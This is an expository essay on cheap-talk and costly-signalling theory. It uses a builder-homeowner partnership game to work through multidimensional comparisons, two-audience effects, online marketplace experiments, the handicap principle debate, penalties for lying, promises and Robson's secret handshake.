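A candidate who wants to be chosen whatever his strengths and weaknesses can still say something credible if the chooser cares about more than one quality. Suppose the homeowner cares about a builder's workmanship and speed, and thinks each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other. If he says his workmanship is better than his speed and she believes him, she will estimate his workmanship at 2/3 and his speed at 1/3. If he says the opposite, the estimates swap. When his chance of getting the job depends on the sum of the two estimates, both claims give him the same chance, so he has no reason to lie.

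Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, prove that a credible comparison exists however much more the speaker cares about one quality than another. They assume that the speaker's preferences do not depend on the truth and that the listener knows them. If the speaker gains more from a high estimate of one quality, the listener must respond less to a message favoring it. In their example, a news network benefits four times as much from exaggerating one political scandal as another. The audience raises its estimate only slightly when the network plays up the scandal it would rather promote, but a lot when it plays up the other.

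In the builder's case, the total is 1 whether he makes the comparison or says nothing, so comparing does not help him. It would help if each customer wanted one outstanding quality. Suppose half of them care only about workmanship and half only about speed, he cannot tell which, and each will hire him if her estimate of the quality she wants is at least 0.6. If he says nothing, both estimates stay at 0.5 and nobody hires him. If he truthfully names his better quality, the half who care about it hire him.

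The listener can learn more when the speaker ranks more qualities. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) compare this to a student's class rank, which can be quite informative about ability even though it only compares the student with others.

These comparisons are fragile because the speaker is honest only while he has nothing to gain either way. A builder who secretly enjoys careful work slightly more than fast work will always say that careful work is his strength. Barton (2022) reports in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* that Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) showed that such equilibria vanish under slight uncertainty about the speaker's preferences. Levy and Razin similarly find in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that, in models like Crawford and Sobel's, adding dimensions when the conflict of interest is large permits communication only under knife-edge assumptions.

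Chakraborty and Harbaugh defend a weaker claim, that an informative equilibrium can survive if unusual preferences are rare enough, or if the speaker has one of a few known sets of preferences and there are more qualities than sets. Barton also finds that a slight concern for the listener, or a slight dislike of lying, can make some of these equilibria stable, though less reliably when there are more than two possible states of the world. A real builder's comparison is probably most credible when he has some small reason to prefer the work he does well.

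Even a stable comparison would not solve the homeowner's problem. The builder's claim to be more honest than he is quick is credible only if he loses as much by seeming slow as he gains by seeming honest. In the partnership game, the chooser's decision depends only on trustworthiness, so a cheat would lose nothing by admitting a weakness in some other quality.

### A second listener

A candidate who cannot speak honestly to one person may be able to do so in front of two. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, model a speaker who is one of two types and whose two listeners each act on what they believe about him. Each type may gain or lose when a listener believes the truth about him rather than the opposite. The speaker can be honest with a listener in private if neither type loses by it. He can be honest in public if neither type loses overall, counting both listeners.

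Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that deals with bond raters and a trade union. Whether or not it is profitable, the firm wants the raters to think it is, so that they rate it highly, and the union to think it isn't, so that the union demands lower wages. Neither listener can therefore believe what the firm says in private. Suppose that a profitable firm gains 3 when the raters learn the truth and loses 2 when the union does, while a struggling firm loses 2 with the raters and gains 3 with the union. Either firm then gains 1 overall by telling the truth in public, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline.

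A second listener can also make a speaker less honest. Someone writing a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the person it describes will read it. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. It happens when the speaker's incentive to mislead one listener outweighs his reason to be honest with the other. They show that it cannot happen if he would be honest with each listener in private.

In the partnership game, a trustworthy candidate gains 2 when the chooser knows his type, and an untrustworthy candidate loses 4. Adding a second listener therefore makes claims honest only if an untrustworthy candidate gains at least 4 when that listener knows his type, and a trustworthy candidate loses no more than 2. A property developer who wants someone to ignore the building regulations might be such a listener, since a dishonest builder who claimed to be honest in front of both the developer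 and the homeowner would lose the developer's business. But if the second listener is another homeowner with the same problem, the dishonest builder stands to gain 8 by lying rather than 4. A larger audience does not make a claim of honesty more credible when everyone in it wants an honest partner.

### Talk before a trial

Most employers and couples have a trial period before they commit. In the preliminary paper *Truthtelling in Matching Markets*, Hagenbach, Koessler and Trégouët (2013) ask whether people can describe themselves honestly before that period starts. Everyone in their model prefers the same type of partner.

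People of high and low type meet at random, exchange free messages and decide whether to begin a trial. They cannot look for anyone else during the trial. They learn each other's types only when it ends, and then decide whether to marry. A low type who claims to be high may get a trial with a high type, but if the high type will reject him after learning his type, the trial wastes his time and he does better to be honest. If the high type would accept him anyway to avoid starting the search again, he gains by lying.

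The outcome depends on how patient people are and how long trials last. Suppose half the population are high types, people value next year at 95% of this year, and a trial has a one-in-four chance of ending each year. If messages carry no information, Hagenbach and colleagues' formula implies that a high type will reject a low one after the trial if a low partner is worth less than about 70% of a high one. If the chance is one in ten, the figure falls to about 49%, so high types settle for low partners more often. Honest messages make people more willing to reject a partner, because they expect to waste less time on unsuitable ones later.

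The chooser must also be able to discover the candidate's type before she commits. A trial may show that a builder is lazy or bad-tempered, but a patient cheat can behave well until it ends. The liar must also gain nothing from the trial itself. In Hagenbach and colleagues' model, a trial is worth no more than being single. But a builder who can steal the deposit on his first day does not care whether the homeowner rejects him afterwards.

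### Evidence from two online markets

Free statements change who deals with whom in real markets. *Sorting through Cheap Talk* (Horton, Johari and Kircher, 2024) reports an experiment on a large online marketplace for freelance work. Between July and December 2013, employers who posted hourly jobs had to say whether they wanted the lowest rates, a mix of experience and value, or the most experienced workers at higher rates. Their answers were free and not binding. The experiment covered 50,877 employers and 220,510 job openings.

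To test whether employers answered honestly, the platform told some that applicants would see their answers and others that applicants would not. Both groups chose the three answers in much the same proportions, and no category of work showed a significant difference. The answers varied with the job, so they were not empty formalities. About 59% of employers seeking administrative support wanted the lowest rates, compared with about 20% of those seeking help with networks and information systems. The test assumes that employers answered sincerely when applicants would not see their answers.

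To measure the effect on applicants, the platform told a third group of employers that it might show their answers, and then decided at random whether to do so. Showing the answer had these effects:

| What the employer said it wanted | Applicants' past earnings on the platform | Applicants' wage bids |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rates | 18% lower | 13% lower |
| A mix of experience and value | 5% higher | 4% higher |
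| Most experienced workers | 7% higher | 10% higher |

Bids changed partly because different workers applied, but the same worker also bid about 10% less for a lowest-rate job when the employer's answer was visible. Across the whole experiment, showing the answers did not detectably change the number of jobs filled, but hours worked per filled job rose by about 5% and the wage bill by about 3%. Since employers on this platform can end a contract at any time, Horton and colleagues take the extra hours as a sign of better matches.

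In their model, employers might be honest because lying would attract the wrong applicants. An employer with a simple job who asked for experts would get better applicants but have to pay for skill he did not need. An employer with a difficult job who asked for the lowest rates would get cheaper applicants who might not be able to do it. Both employers have reason to be honest only if their needs differ enough. After the experiment, the platform showed every employer's answer to applicants, and the share of employers choosing each answer stayed fairly stable.

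Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, find a similar trade-off among sellers in millions of online negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8–12% lower than items at other prices, but were 15–25% more likely to sell. A seller in a hurry may welcome this exchange, while a patient seller would rather wait for a better price, so sellers can use round numbers to signal honestly that they will accept less. Because sellers chose their own prices, this evidence is less direct than that from a randomised experiment, but Backus and colleagues also find signs that different sellers choose different kinds of price and that buyers revise their beliefs accordingly.

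### When trustworthiness behaves like fit

Neither study tested people's claims to be honest. The employers revealed how much they would pay for experience, and the sellers revealed how eager they were to sell. People want different things in these cases, so a false statement brings them a worse deal. But every homeowner wants a trustworthy builder, and an untrustworthy builder gains the most from being thought trustworthy. Evidence that free talk sorts people by fit therefore gives little reason to believe that it shows who can be trusted.

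Trustworthiness behaves like fit when an untrustworthy candidate is better off if the chooser does not trust him. This is most plausible when he would let her down because he cannot or does not want to do what she needs. A builder with too much work may fail to finish a large job on time, but taking it on would hurt him too, so he has a reason to admit that he is busy. A trainee who intends to leave within a year may prefer an ordinary job to a long apprenticeship that pays little until the end. Someone who wants to sell a company quickly would be a bad partner for a person who wants to keep it, but he may be a reliable partner for someone else who wants to sell. He is better off looking for that partner than hiding his plans.

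The chooser can sometimes bring this about by changing the terms, as she does by monitoring in the partnership game. Just rewarding cheats for identifying themselves does not work there. A cheat expects 5 from a partnership, so the chooser would have to make the limited deal worth at least 5 to him. But a trustworthy candidate gets only 3 from a partnership, so he would then claim to be a cheat.

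## The view that the cost should fall on the liar

The chooser cannot reward cheats for admitting what they are, but a cheat would also tell the truth if lying harmed him enough. This would not harm honest candidates, since they do not lie. Biologists developed the idea as a correction to the theory of costly signalling, and economists have applied similar reasoning to guilt and promises.

### Signals that are free for honest senders

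Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, argue that an honest signal need not cost its sender anything, even when sender and receiver have conflicting interests. They begin with a deliberately crude example. Each animal has a hidden quality and can signal any level of it. Signalling a level up to its true quality costs nothing, but signalling a higher one is fatal. Since every animal gains by seeming better, each signals the highest level it safely can, which is its true quality. Observers can therefore believe the signals, even though sending them costs the animals nothing.

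Real costs do not jump from nothing to death, and honesty does not require them to. An animal gains by exaggerating if a slightly higher signal adds more benefit than cost. To keep the animal honest, the added cost must equal the added benefit at the honest signal and exceed it above that point. Honesty therefore depends on how fast the cost rises at the honest signal, not on the total cost of reaching that signal. Lachmann and colleagues construct an example in which the cost changes smoothly. Raising the signal adds almost no cost while the signal is below the animal's true quality. At the true quality, the added cost equals the added benefit, and just above it the added cost approaches twice the added benefit. By making this change more abrupt, they can bring an honest animal's total cost as close to zero as they like.

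Grafen had proved that honest signals must be costly, but he assumed that all advertising lowers a male's fitness if nothing else changes. The crude example drops this assumption, while the smooth one keeps it and shows that the cost can still be trivial. Lachmann and colleagues trace the earlier predictions of costly signals to the cost formulas theorists had chosen. In H. C. J. Godfray's well-known model of chicks begging their parents for food, for example, a given amount of begging costs hungry and well-fed chicks the same. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, confirm that the prediction of costly begging depends on this assumption. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, studied a simpler model of one relative asking another for help. They found honest signals that cost nothing and left both relatives better off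 than costly ones did.

In the partnership game, a signal that lowered cheats' payoff by 4 and left trustworthy candidates' payoff unchanged would separate the two types, and trustworthy candidates would keep their whole gain from being trusted. But a penalty that falls only on cheats is hard to find.

### Peacocks and sparrows

Some signals are costly for honest senders and others are nearly free. Lachmann and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the peacock's tail with the male sparrow's black bib, a classic, though disputed, example of a cheap signal. A larger bib indicates a better fighter. It costs very little to grow, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. A sparrow that doubts a rival's bib can test it by coming closer or starting a fight. A peahen has no such test, because a male's genetic quality shows only later, in the survival and fertility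 of her chicks. She cannot identify or punish a deceptive male in time, so the cost has to come from growing and carrying the tail.

Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect cheap signals where the two sides' interests coincide or where receivers can check the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. They expect people to use costly signals when they meet only once, when nobody can verify the quality being claimed, and when a liar stands to gain more than he expects to lose through punishment. The homeowner's problem meets all these conditions if she will never deal with the builder again and nobody else will hear what he did. But she discovers his type after she pays him, so a free claim could work if her discovery had consequences for him.

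Human language seems to depend on penalties that listeners impose, because making words costly to produce could not keep speakers honest. Lachmann and colleagues imagine a man who asks a relative for food by naming a goat, a rabbit or an apple and then a number from one to three. Saying "two" would have to be costly enough to stop someone who needs one goat from asking for two, but it would then be too costly to use when asking for apples. A listener can avoid this problem by penalising the whole request if it turns out to be false.

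Listeners can also choose which falsehoods to punish. Suppose a car does 20 miles to the gallon. If the dealer says it does 30, the buyer may sue him or tell her friends. If he says it does 10, she is unlikely to complain, although that is just as far from the truth. The penalty therefore rises sharply in the direction the speaker is tempted to exaggerate, as it does in the mathematical example.

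Penalties of this kind are harder for senders to reduce. A sender gains by finding an easier way to produce a signal, and a series of such discoveries can make the signal worthless, but he has no similar control over how receivers punish him. Mistakes become harmful, however, because a sparrow that misreads an honest bib may start a fight that hurts both birds. Lachmann and colleagues also acknowledge that a complete theory would have to explain why anyone takes the trouble to punish liars.

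### The case against the handicap principle

Számadó has since argued, with several groups of colleagues, that biologists should abandon Zahavi's handicap principle. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) propose replacing it with signalling trade-off theory. They define a trade-off as a relation between two quantities in which one can rise only if the other falls, as with a male's chances of mating and of surviving. On their account, signals are honest when better and worse senders face different trade-offs, so that a signal that benefits a better sender on balance would harm a worse one.

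Proponents of this view object to the handicap principle on theoretical grounds, arguing that a cost paid by honest senders is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derive this for a broad class of models. They describe a sender's fitness near the honest signal by its level, slope and curvature. Honesty requires the slope to be zero and the curvature to make the honest signal a peak, so that the sender loses by moving in either direction. The level can be anything, because a fixed gain or loss that a sender of a given quality receives whatever he signals does not affect whether he exaggerates. An honest signal may therefore be costly, free or even beneficial to send.

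The theory also predicts when signals will be dishonest. *The trade-offs of honest and dishonest signals* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2023) gives the example of toxic butterflies whose wing patterns warn birds not to eat them. If an edible species can produce the same pattern with the same trade-offs, it will gain by doing so.

Számadó, Zachar and Penn also argue that the evidence for handicaps is weak. Many honest signals are costly to produce, but this does not show that the cost makes them honest. Researchers have often measured the energy a signal uses and treated it as a loss of fitness, although an animal that spends energy on attracting mates may leave more offspring as a result. Studies of peacocks have found that the train does not hinder movement. In a classic 1982 experiment, Malte Andersson altered the tails of male widowbirds. On this reading, his results showed that long tails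 bring males a net benefit rather than being wasteful.

Defenders of costly signalling can accept much of this. Számadó and his co-authors quote Biernaskie and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that the theory is fundamentally about the potential cost of faking a signal, whether or not honest senders bear much cost. If costly signalling means this, it is compatible with Lachmann and colleagues' result, and the remaining disagreement is largely about terminology. Spence's argument also still holds, since it requires a difference in cost between the two groups of workers and attaches no value to waste. But Zahavi's stronger claim that signals are reliable because they are wasteful is no longer tenable.

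Defenders can also point out that honest senders will often bear a cost in practice. The cost of growing a tail or studying for a degree may not rise abruptly at the point where a signal becomes dishonest, and receivers cannot punish lies they never detect. Trade-off theory is also weakened by the breadth of its central term. When parties have conflicting interests, a signal can be honest only if lying would leave the sender worse off in some way, and the theory counts almost any such loss as part of a trade-off. It becomes testable only when someone specifies the trade-off in advance.

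### An experiment with students

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) specified the trade-offs by setting the prices of signals in a laboratory game. They recruited 196 students in Budapest for 12 sessions. In each round, a computer made some students senders of high or low quality and others receivers. A sender chose one of two neutral symbols, and a receiver saw the symbol and decided whether to give the sender a resource. The sender earned 1,200 forints for getting the resource. The receiver earned 1,200 for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one. Everyone then learned the sender's quality, and the computer reassigned the roles. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and each group played three of the game's nine versions.

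The versions differed in what the high signal cost a high-quality sender, who paid 100 forints, paid nothing or earned 100. They also differed in how much more the high signal cost than the low one. The difference was zero in some versions, 1,500 for everybody in others, and in the rest 1,500 for low-quality senders but only 200 for high-quality ones. With these last prices, a low-quality sender would lose 300 by faking the high signal even if the receiver believed him, while a high-quality sender would gain 1,000 by sending it.

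Számadó and colleagues interpret the handicap principle as predicting that signals will be honest when high-quality senders have to pay for them. Trade-off theory instead predicts honesty when the extra cost is lower for high-quality senders, whatever they pay in total. The results favoured trade-off theory's prediction.

| Extra price of the high signal | Signals that matched the sender's quality | Receivers' decisions that followed the signal | Correct decisions |
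|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everybody | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 66% | 58% |

By contrast, the proportion of honest signals was 59% when high-quality senders earned money from the high signal, 57% when it was free and 60% when they paid for it. These differences could be due to chance.

Honesty was far from complete even with the most favourable prices. By the last rounds, more than 90% of low-quality senders were using the low signal, but only about 65% of high-quality senders were using the high one. Számadó and colleagues suggest that 20 rounds may have been too few for people to learn the best strategy. Some students also tried to be informative when they could not profit from it. High-quality senders used the high signal more often than low-quality ones even when it cost everybody an extra 1,500. This may be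 because they disliked deception, or because students who switched between roles stood to gain from an honest system.

The experiment is good evidence that a difference in prices matters, which Spence would also have predicted. It is a weaker test of whether the total cost matters, because that cost varied by only 100 forints in either direction, less than a tenth of the prize.

### Exposure and exclusion

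In the laboratory, the experimenters set the penalty for lying, but a market can impose one by excluding people who cheat. Suppose that a builder in the partnership game meets a new homeowner each period and values each period at 0.9 of the one before. Each time he cheats, there is a probability *q* that someone exposes him. If that happens, the market's operator bars him permanently and he earns nothing more. As in the example of the building inspector, an untrustworthy builder cannot do the work properly even if he tries.

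Suppose also that homeowners believe what builders tell them. An untrustworthy builder can admit what he is or lie about it.

1. If he always admits it, he gets a limited deal worth 1 every period. The total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10.
2. If he lies, he takes 5 at once. With probability 1 − *q* he stays in the market and can do the same again next period. The total is 5/(1 − 0.9(1 − *q*)).
3. Lying is worth less than 10 if 0.9(1 − *q*) is less than one half, which means that *q* must be greater than 4/9.

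If one cheat in five is exposed, lying is worth about 17.9 to an untrustworthy builder, so he will lie. If three in five are exposed, lying is worth about 7.8 and he does better to admit that he is untrustworthy. A trustworthy builder always says that he is trustworthy, because he gets 30 from a series of partnerships and only 10 from limited deals. When *q*, the chance that a cheat is exposed, is above 4/9, free talk separates the two types completely. The homeowner averages 2, and honest builders give up nothing. Nobody cheats, so the operator never has to bar anyone.

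An untrustworthy builder who could do the work would earn 3 every period by behaving well, and he would prefer this to cheating if *q* exceeded 2/27, or about 7%.

Exclusion deters only people who care about the future. If *d* is the value of the next period relative to this one, honesty is strictly better only when the chance of exposure, *q*, is greater than 4(1 − *d*)/*d*. When *d* is 0.95, this threshold is about 21%. When *d* is 0.8 or below, even certain exposure does not make honesty strictly better, because the builder has already taken his 5.

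False accusations make honest builders lose out again, as misread bibs do to sparrows. If an honest builder in a partnership faces a 5% risk each period of being wrongly exposed, his total falls from 30 to about 20.7. Once the risk passes 2/9, he prefers limited deals.

### The value of an honest admission

These results depend on what an untrustworthy builder earns when he admits what he is. Suppose homeowners are wary of people who say they cannot be trusted, and offer them work worth only 0.5 per period. Admitting it then earns him 5 in total, half as much as before. Lying also earns him 5 if exposure is certain, and more if it is not, so no rate of exposure makes honesty strictly better.

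| What an admitted cheat earns each period | Exposure rate above which he prefers to admit it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 0.75 | 63% |
| 0.5 or less | none |

An operator who wants candid answers therefore has to leave some worthwhile business for people who give them. Many markets leave them none. An applicant who tells an employer that he should not handle money may get no job, even one that does not involve handling it. If the operator responds to widespread lying by treating admitted cheats more harshly, she makes lying more attractive.

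A heavier penalty could deter a cheat from lying even when admitting the truth would earn him little. If he had to repay what he took when exposed, and exposure was certain, he would gain nothing by lying, and even a small income from limited deals would be enough to keep him honest. But if admission earned him nothing, he would have no reason to make it. He would do just as well to stay out of the market, and choosers would lose the limited deals they could have made with him.

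### Dealing with the same person again

A chooser who meets the same candidate repeatedly can punish a lie herself by no longer believing him. In *Cheap talk when interests conflict*, Silk, Kaldor and Boyd (2000) use a game-theoretic model to show that honest, low-cost signals can evolve in this way. Earlier work had found such signals where both animals had a strong enough interest in coordinating. The 2000 model doesn't assume this interest and requires only that the animals meet repeatedly. Silk and colleagues also report that female rhesus macaques seem to use honest, low-cost calls to ease their dealings with one another when their interests conflict.

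A variant of the partnership game shows how this can work. A homeowner regularly needs work from the same builder. In half of the periods he has a full crew and can honour a partnership, but in the rest he is short of men and would let her down. Only he knows which it is. She believes him until she catches him in a lie, and from then on she offers only limited deals.

If he is honest, he gets 3 when he has a crew and 1 when he does not, for an average of 2. Lying when he has no crew brings him an extra 4 now, but she will not believe him later when he does have one, so his later average falls from 2 to 1. If each period is worth 0.9 of the one before, this loss has a present value of 9, more than the 4 he gains, so he tells the truth. He does the same whenever each period is worth more than 0.8 of the one before.

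This gives no protection against a builder who is always short of men, because he has no good weeks to look forward to. He would get a limited deal every period if he always admitted the shortage, whereas lying once gets him 5 and then limited deals for ever, so he loses nothing by lying. Repeated dealing makes a candidate honest about circumstances that change, but a permanently untrustworthy one will be honest only if lying leads to something worse than the limited deal.

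The homeowner finds out about each lie because she suffers from it. *Honesty through repeated interactions* (2016) extends the idea to cases in which the receiver never directly observes a deception. In its model, one individual asks another for help, and repeated dealings can keep the requests honest without a visible signalling cost. The homeowner could, for example, count how often the builder claims to have a full crew. A builder who has one half the time should not claim to have one every week.

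### Candidates who dislike lying

A penalty can also come from the liar's own feelings. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt benefit people by committing them to behave honestly. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating will not do it even when nobody could catch him. He misses some opportunities as a result, but he is a valuable partner if others can recognise what he is like. Frank thought that they often can, because emotions affect people's faces and voices in ways that are hard to control. He also considered these signs imperfect, and examining a partner closely takes effort. In his account, people stop checking when nearly everyone is honest, which lets cheats do well until they become common enough that people look more carefully, so the population settles at a mixture of honest people and cheats.

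In the partnership game, the signs would not have to be very reliable. The chooser needs to be two-thirds sure that a candidate is trustworthy, and a sign will make her that sure if it is at least twice as common among trustworthy candidates as among cheats. If 80% of trustworthy candidates and 30% of cheats make a good impression, a candidate who makes one has about a 73% chance of being trustworthy. Conversation may help the chooser by giving cheats an occasion to lie and perhaps look uncomfortable.

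Conscience can also make words informative when nothing shows in the speaker's face. Suppose that a share *s* of untrustworthy candidates will not say "you can trust me" because it would be a lie, and that everyone else says it. The probability that a candidate who says it is trustworthy is then 1/(2 − *s*), which reaches 2/3 when *s* is one half. When *s* is higher than that, the chooser offers a partnership to everyone who makes the claim, and her average payoff is 2*s*. If *s* is 0.6, for example, she gets 1.2 instead of 1. The untrustworthy candidates who lie get 5, and those who won't lie get 1.

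At least half of the cheats must therefore be people who would keep the homeowner's money but would not lie to get it. Few deliberate thieves seem likely to fit that description. The assumption is more plausible for builders who would let her down because they are disorganised or overcommitted, and who would feel bad about denying it.

Suppose instead that every cheat dislikes lying but none refuses outright, and that making the false claim feels as bad to each of them as losing 2. If everyone who made the claim got a partnership, cheats would still lie, because a partnership gains them 4. But in one equilibrium, half of the cheats make the claim, and the chooser gives partnerships to half of the candidates who make it. Cheats then gain nothing on average by lying. Trustworthy candidates feel no discomfort in making the claim, so they average 2 instead of 1. The chooser still averages 1.

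*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model, in which candidates want the chooser to overrate them somewhat. Each candidate makes a formal report, which costs more the further it is from the truth, and informal remarks, which are free. The cost might be the time needed to fabricate consistent figures, the risk of an audit, damage to a reputation or a bad conscience. When it is large, weaker candidates can reveal their quality through their reports. When it is very small, there are equilibria in which everyone files the most flattering report possible, so only the remarks can be informative.

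Kartik uses this model to argue that even a tiny cost of lying can rule out babbling. In the earlier example, each candidate wants a response 0.1 above the one that suits his type. If the chooser ignores what candidates say, she gives everyone a response of 0.5, but the lowest type, at 0, wants 0.1. Kartik assumes that the chooser would attribute an unusually modest report to the lowest type and respond with 0. The lowest type would rather make that report, since 0 is much closer to what he wants, so babbling can't last. With two categories, he already gets 0.15 and has no reason to single himself out.

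This argument does not help in the partnership game. A cheat there gains nothing by standing out as a cheat, since he gets the limited deal in any case.

### Promises

A dislike of breaking promises can help the chooser more than a dislike of lying. An untrustworthy person who refuses to lie about it only rules himself out, while someone who cannot bear to break a promise becomes trustworthy by making one. His promise is *self-committing*, which means that once the chooser believes it, he has a reason to keep it.

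Suppose untrustworthy candidates can do the work, and all candidates promise to do it. A cheat gets 5 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it, so he will keep it if guilt would lower his payoff from breaking it by more than 2. If a share *h* of the cheats feel this much guilt, the chance that a candidate will honour the partnership is (1 + *h*)/2, which reaches the necessary 2/3 when *h* is one third. If guilt only stopped people from lying about themselves, half of the cheats would need to feel it.

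The guilt has to be strong enough to outweigh the temptation. In *Promises and Endogenous Reneging Costs*, Heller and Sturrock (2017) ask how strong it is likely to become over time. In their model, two partners each promise a level of effort between 0 and 1 and then decide how hard to work. Each receives the product of the two efforts, minus *c*/2 times the square of his own effort, where *c* is a little more than 1. Without guilt, each would like to work slightly less than the other. Both expect this, so neither works at all. Heller and Sturrock then add guilt about breaking promises, which lowers a partner's payoff by λ/2 times the square of the gap between the effort he promised and the effort he made.

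The result depends on the size of λ. If both partners have very little of this dislike, their promises are not credible. If both have a great deal, their promises are credible, but each wants to promise slightly less than the other, and they end up promising nothing. Partners with an intermediate level can rely on each other fairly well and still respond to a low promise by working less, so each promises the maximum. For example, if *c* is 1.2 and λ is 2.4, Heller and Sturrock's formulas imply that both partners promise 1 and deliver about 0.92. Each gets a payoff of 0.34, compared with 0.40 if both had kept their promises in full.

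Heller and Sturrock then let λ evolve, assuming that people with higher material payoffs become more common. If partners can usually observe each other's λ and *c* is below 1.24, the population has a single stable level of λ, the highest at which two similar partners still promise the maximum. This level is about 2.4 when *c* is 1.2. If partners can only occasionally observe each other's λ, the result is weaker, but some dislike of breaking promises survives. This supports Frank's view that a conscience benefits its owner when others can see it. Heller and Sturrock suggest that people might learn a partner's λ from the partner's past behaviour.

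The model fits coauthors or business partners who might do a little less than they promised. It gives weaker support for trusting the builder, because neither partner in the model can run off with the other's money. Heller and Sturrock, however, were trying to explain why people in experiments often keep promises to strangers even when they would gain by breaking them.

### Whether such talk is still cheap

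Theorists disagree about whether talk counts as cheap when liars suffer for it. Lachmann and colleagues treat the punishment that receivers impose as part of a signal's cost. Silk and colleagues use the term "cheap talk" for signals that cost little to produce and stay honest because the parties deal with each other repeatedly.

By definition, a candidate's talk is not cheap if changing his words would change his payoff even when everything he does afterward and everything the listener does in response stay the same.

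Talk stays cheap when the operator bars cheats, because she bars a builder who takes the money and does no work whether he promised to be reliable or said nothing. It also stays cheap when the homeowner stops believing a builder who has lied. Her reaction depends on what he said, but it is a listener's response. Either penalty can be severe without making the words themselves costly.

A fine for making a false statement is different, because the builder would avoid it by saying nothing and behaving the same way. Guilt about lying or breaking a promise also depends directly on what he said. Strictly speaking, these penalties make his claim a costly signal, although honest candidates can send it without penalty. Kartik calls it "almost-cheap talk" when the penalty is small.

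To punish cheating, the market's operator needs to know only what the builder did with the money, but to punish a false statement, she also needs to know what he said and whether it was false at the time. For example, a builder who meant to finish the job but went bankrupt may have told the truth.

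## The objection that mimics will copy any free message

Sceptics argue that any free message that wins partnerships will attract people who send it only for that purpose, until choosers stop listening. A fine, a guilty conscience or a shared interest in a good match can each stop a cheat from saying what honest candidates say, but sceptics doubt that these deterrents are common enough in real markets. The objection covers promises as well as claims about character. It doesn't require anyone to plan a deception, since mimics can spread simply because they do better than other people.

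### Promises to cooperate

Farrell and Rabin describe the prisoner's dilemma as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each decide how hard to work. Susan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Roberto works hard | Roberto slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Susan works hard | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan slacks | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan says that she will work hard and expects Roberto to do the same. Her promise is not self-committing, because if he believes it and works hard, she gets 8 by slacking and only 7 by keeping her word. It is not self-signalling either, because she wants him to work hard whatever she intends to do. Roberto also does better by slacking, even if he believes her, so both of them slack whatever they say. A builder who could do the work but would rather keep the money is in Susan's position when he promises to finish the job.

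The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a subtler problem in 1990 with a version of the stag hunt. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0, and the other, who has the rabbits to herself, gets 8.

Artemis says, "I plan to hunt stag." This is self-committing, because if she expects Calliope to believe it and hunt stag, she gets 9 by hunting stag and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because she would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits. She would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and 7 if Calliope also hunted rabbits. Aumann therefore concluded that the message should not persuade Calliope. Calliope would need a lot of persuading in any case. If she thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability *p*,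 she can expect 9*p* from hunting stag and 7 + *p* from hunting rabbits, so *p* must be at least 7/8 for stag to be as good a choice as rabbits.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that Aumann's argument has force, but they suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate on hunting stag. One point in their favour is that Artemis has no reason to lie if she is confident that Calliope will believe her, because hunting stag is then her best choice. She would lie only if she thought there was more than a one-in-eight chance that Calliope would hunt rabbits anyway. Calliope therefore has to judge how confident Artemis is, which may be easier than judging whether she is honest. Hunters who are used to believing each other have no reason to stop, although Aumann's argument suggests that words alone may not be enough for them to start.

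Competing firms face a similar problem when one says, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." If each will hold back only as long as the other does, and both care enough about future profits, the proposal is self-committing. A firm that intended to cheat would make the same proposal, since it would profit while its rival held back. Yet Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law does not treat such talk as harmless, and that experimental evidence generally supports the law.

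### The secret handshake

In evolutionary models, a message can start without meaning and acquire one if people who send it behave differently from people who don't. Strategies that earn more become more common, through inheritance or imitation. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, used this approach to show how a meaningless message can bring cooperation into a population that has none, an effect he called the secret handshake. With the payoffs of Susan and Roberto's project, it works as follows.

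1. Everyone slacks and gets 6. Nobody uses a certain gesture, such as a tap on the nose.
2. A few mutants appear who tap their noses. They work hard with anyone else who does so and slack with everyone else. If they make up 1% of the population, they get 6 in 99 meetings out of 100 and 7 in the other. Their average is 6.01, so they spread.
3. Eventually nearly everyone uses the handshake, and the average payoff approaches 7.
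4. A mimic then appears who taps his nose and slacks. He gets 8 from each handshaker he meets, and the handshaker gets 5. In every meeting with someone who taps, a mimic earns 1 more than a handshaker would.
5. Mimics take over, and everyone is back to 6. The gesture no longer has any effect, so people can drop it without loss, and a new handshake can begin.

Compared with someone who never signals and always slacks, a handshaker gains 1 from meeting another handshaker and loses 1 from meeting a mimic. Handshakers therefore do better than these slackers only while they outnumber the mimics.

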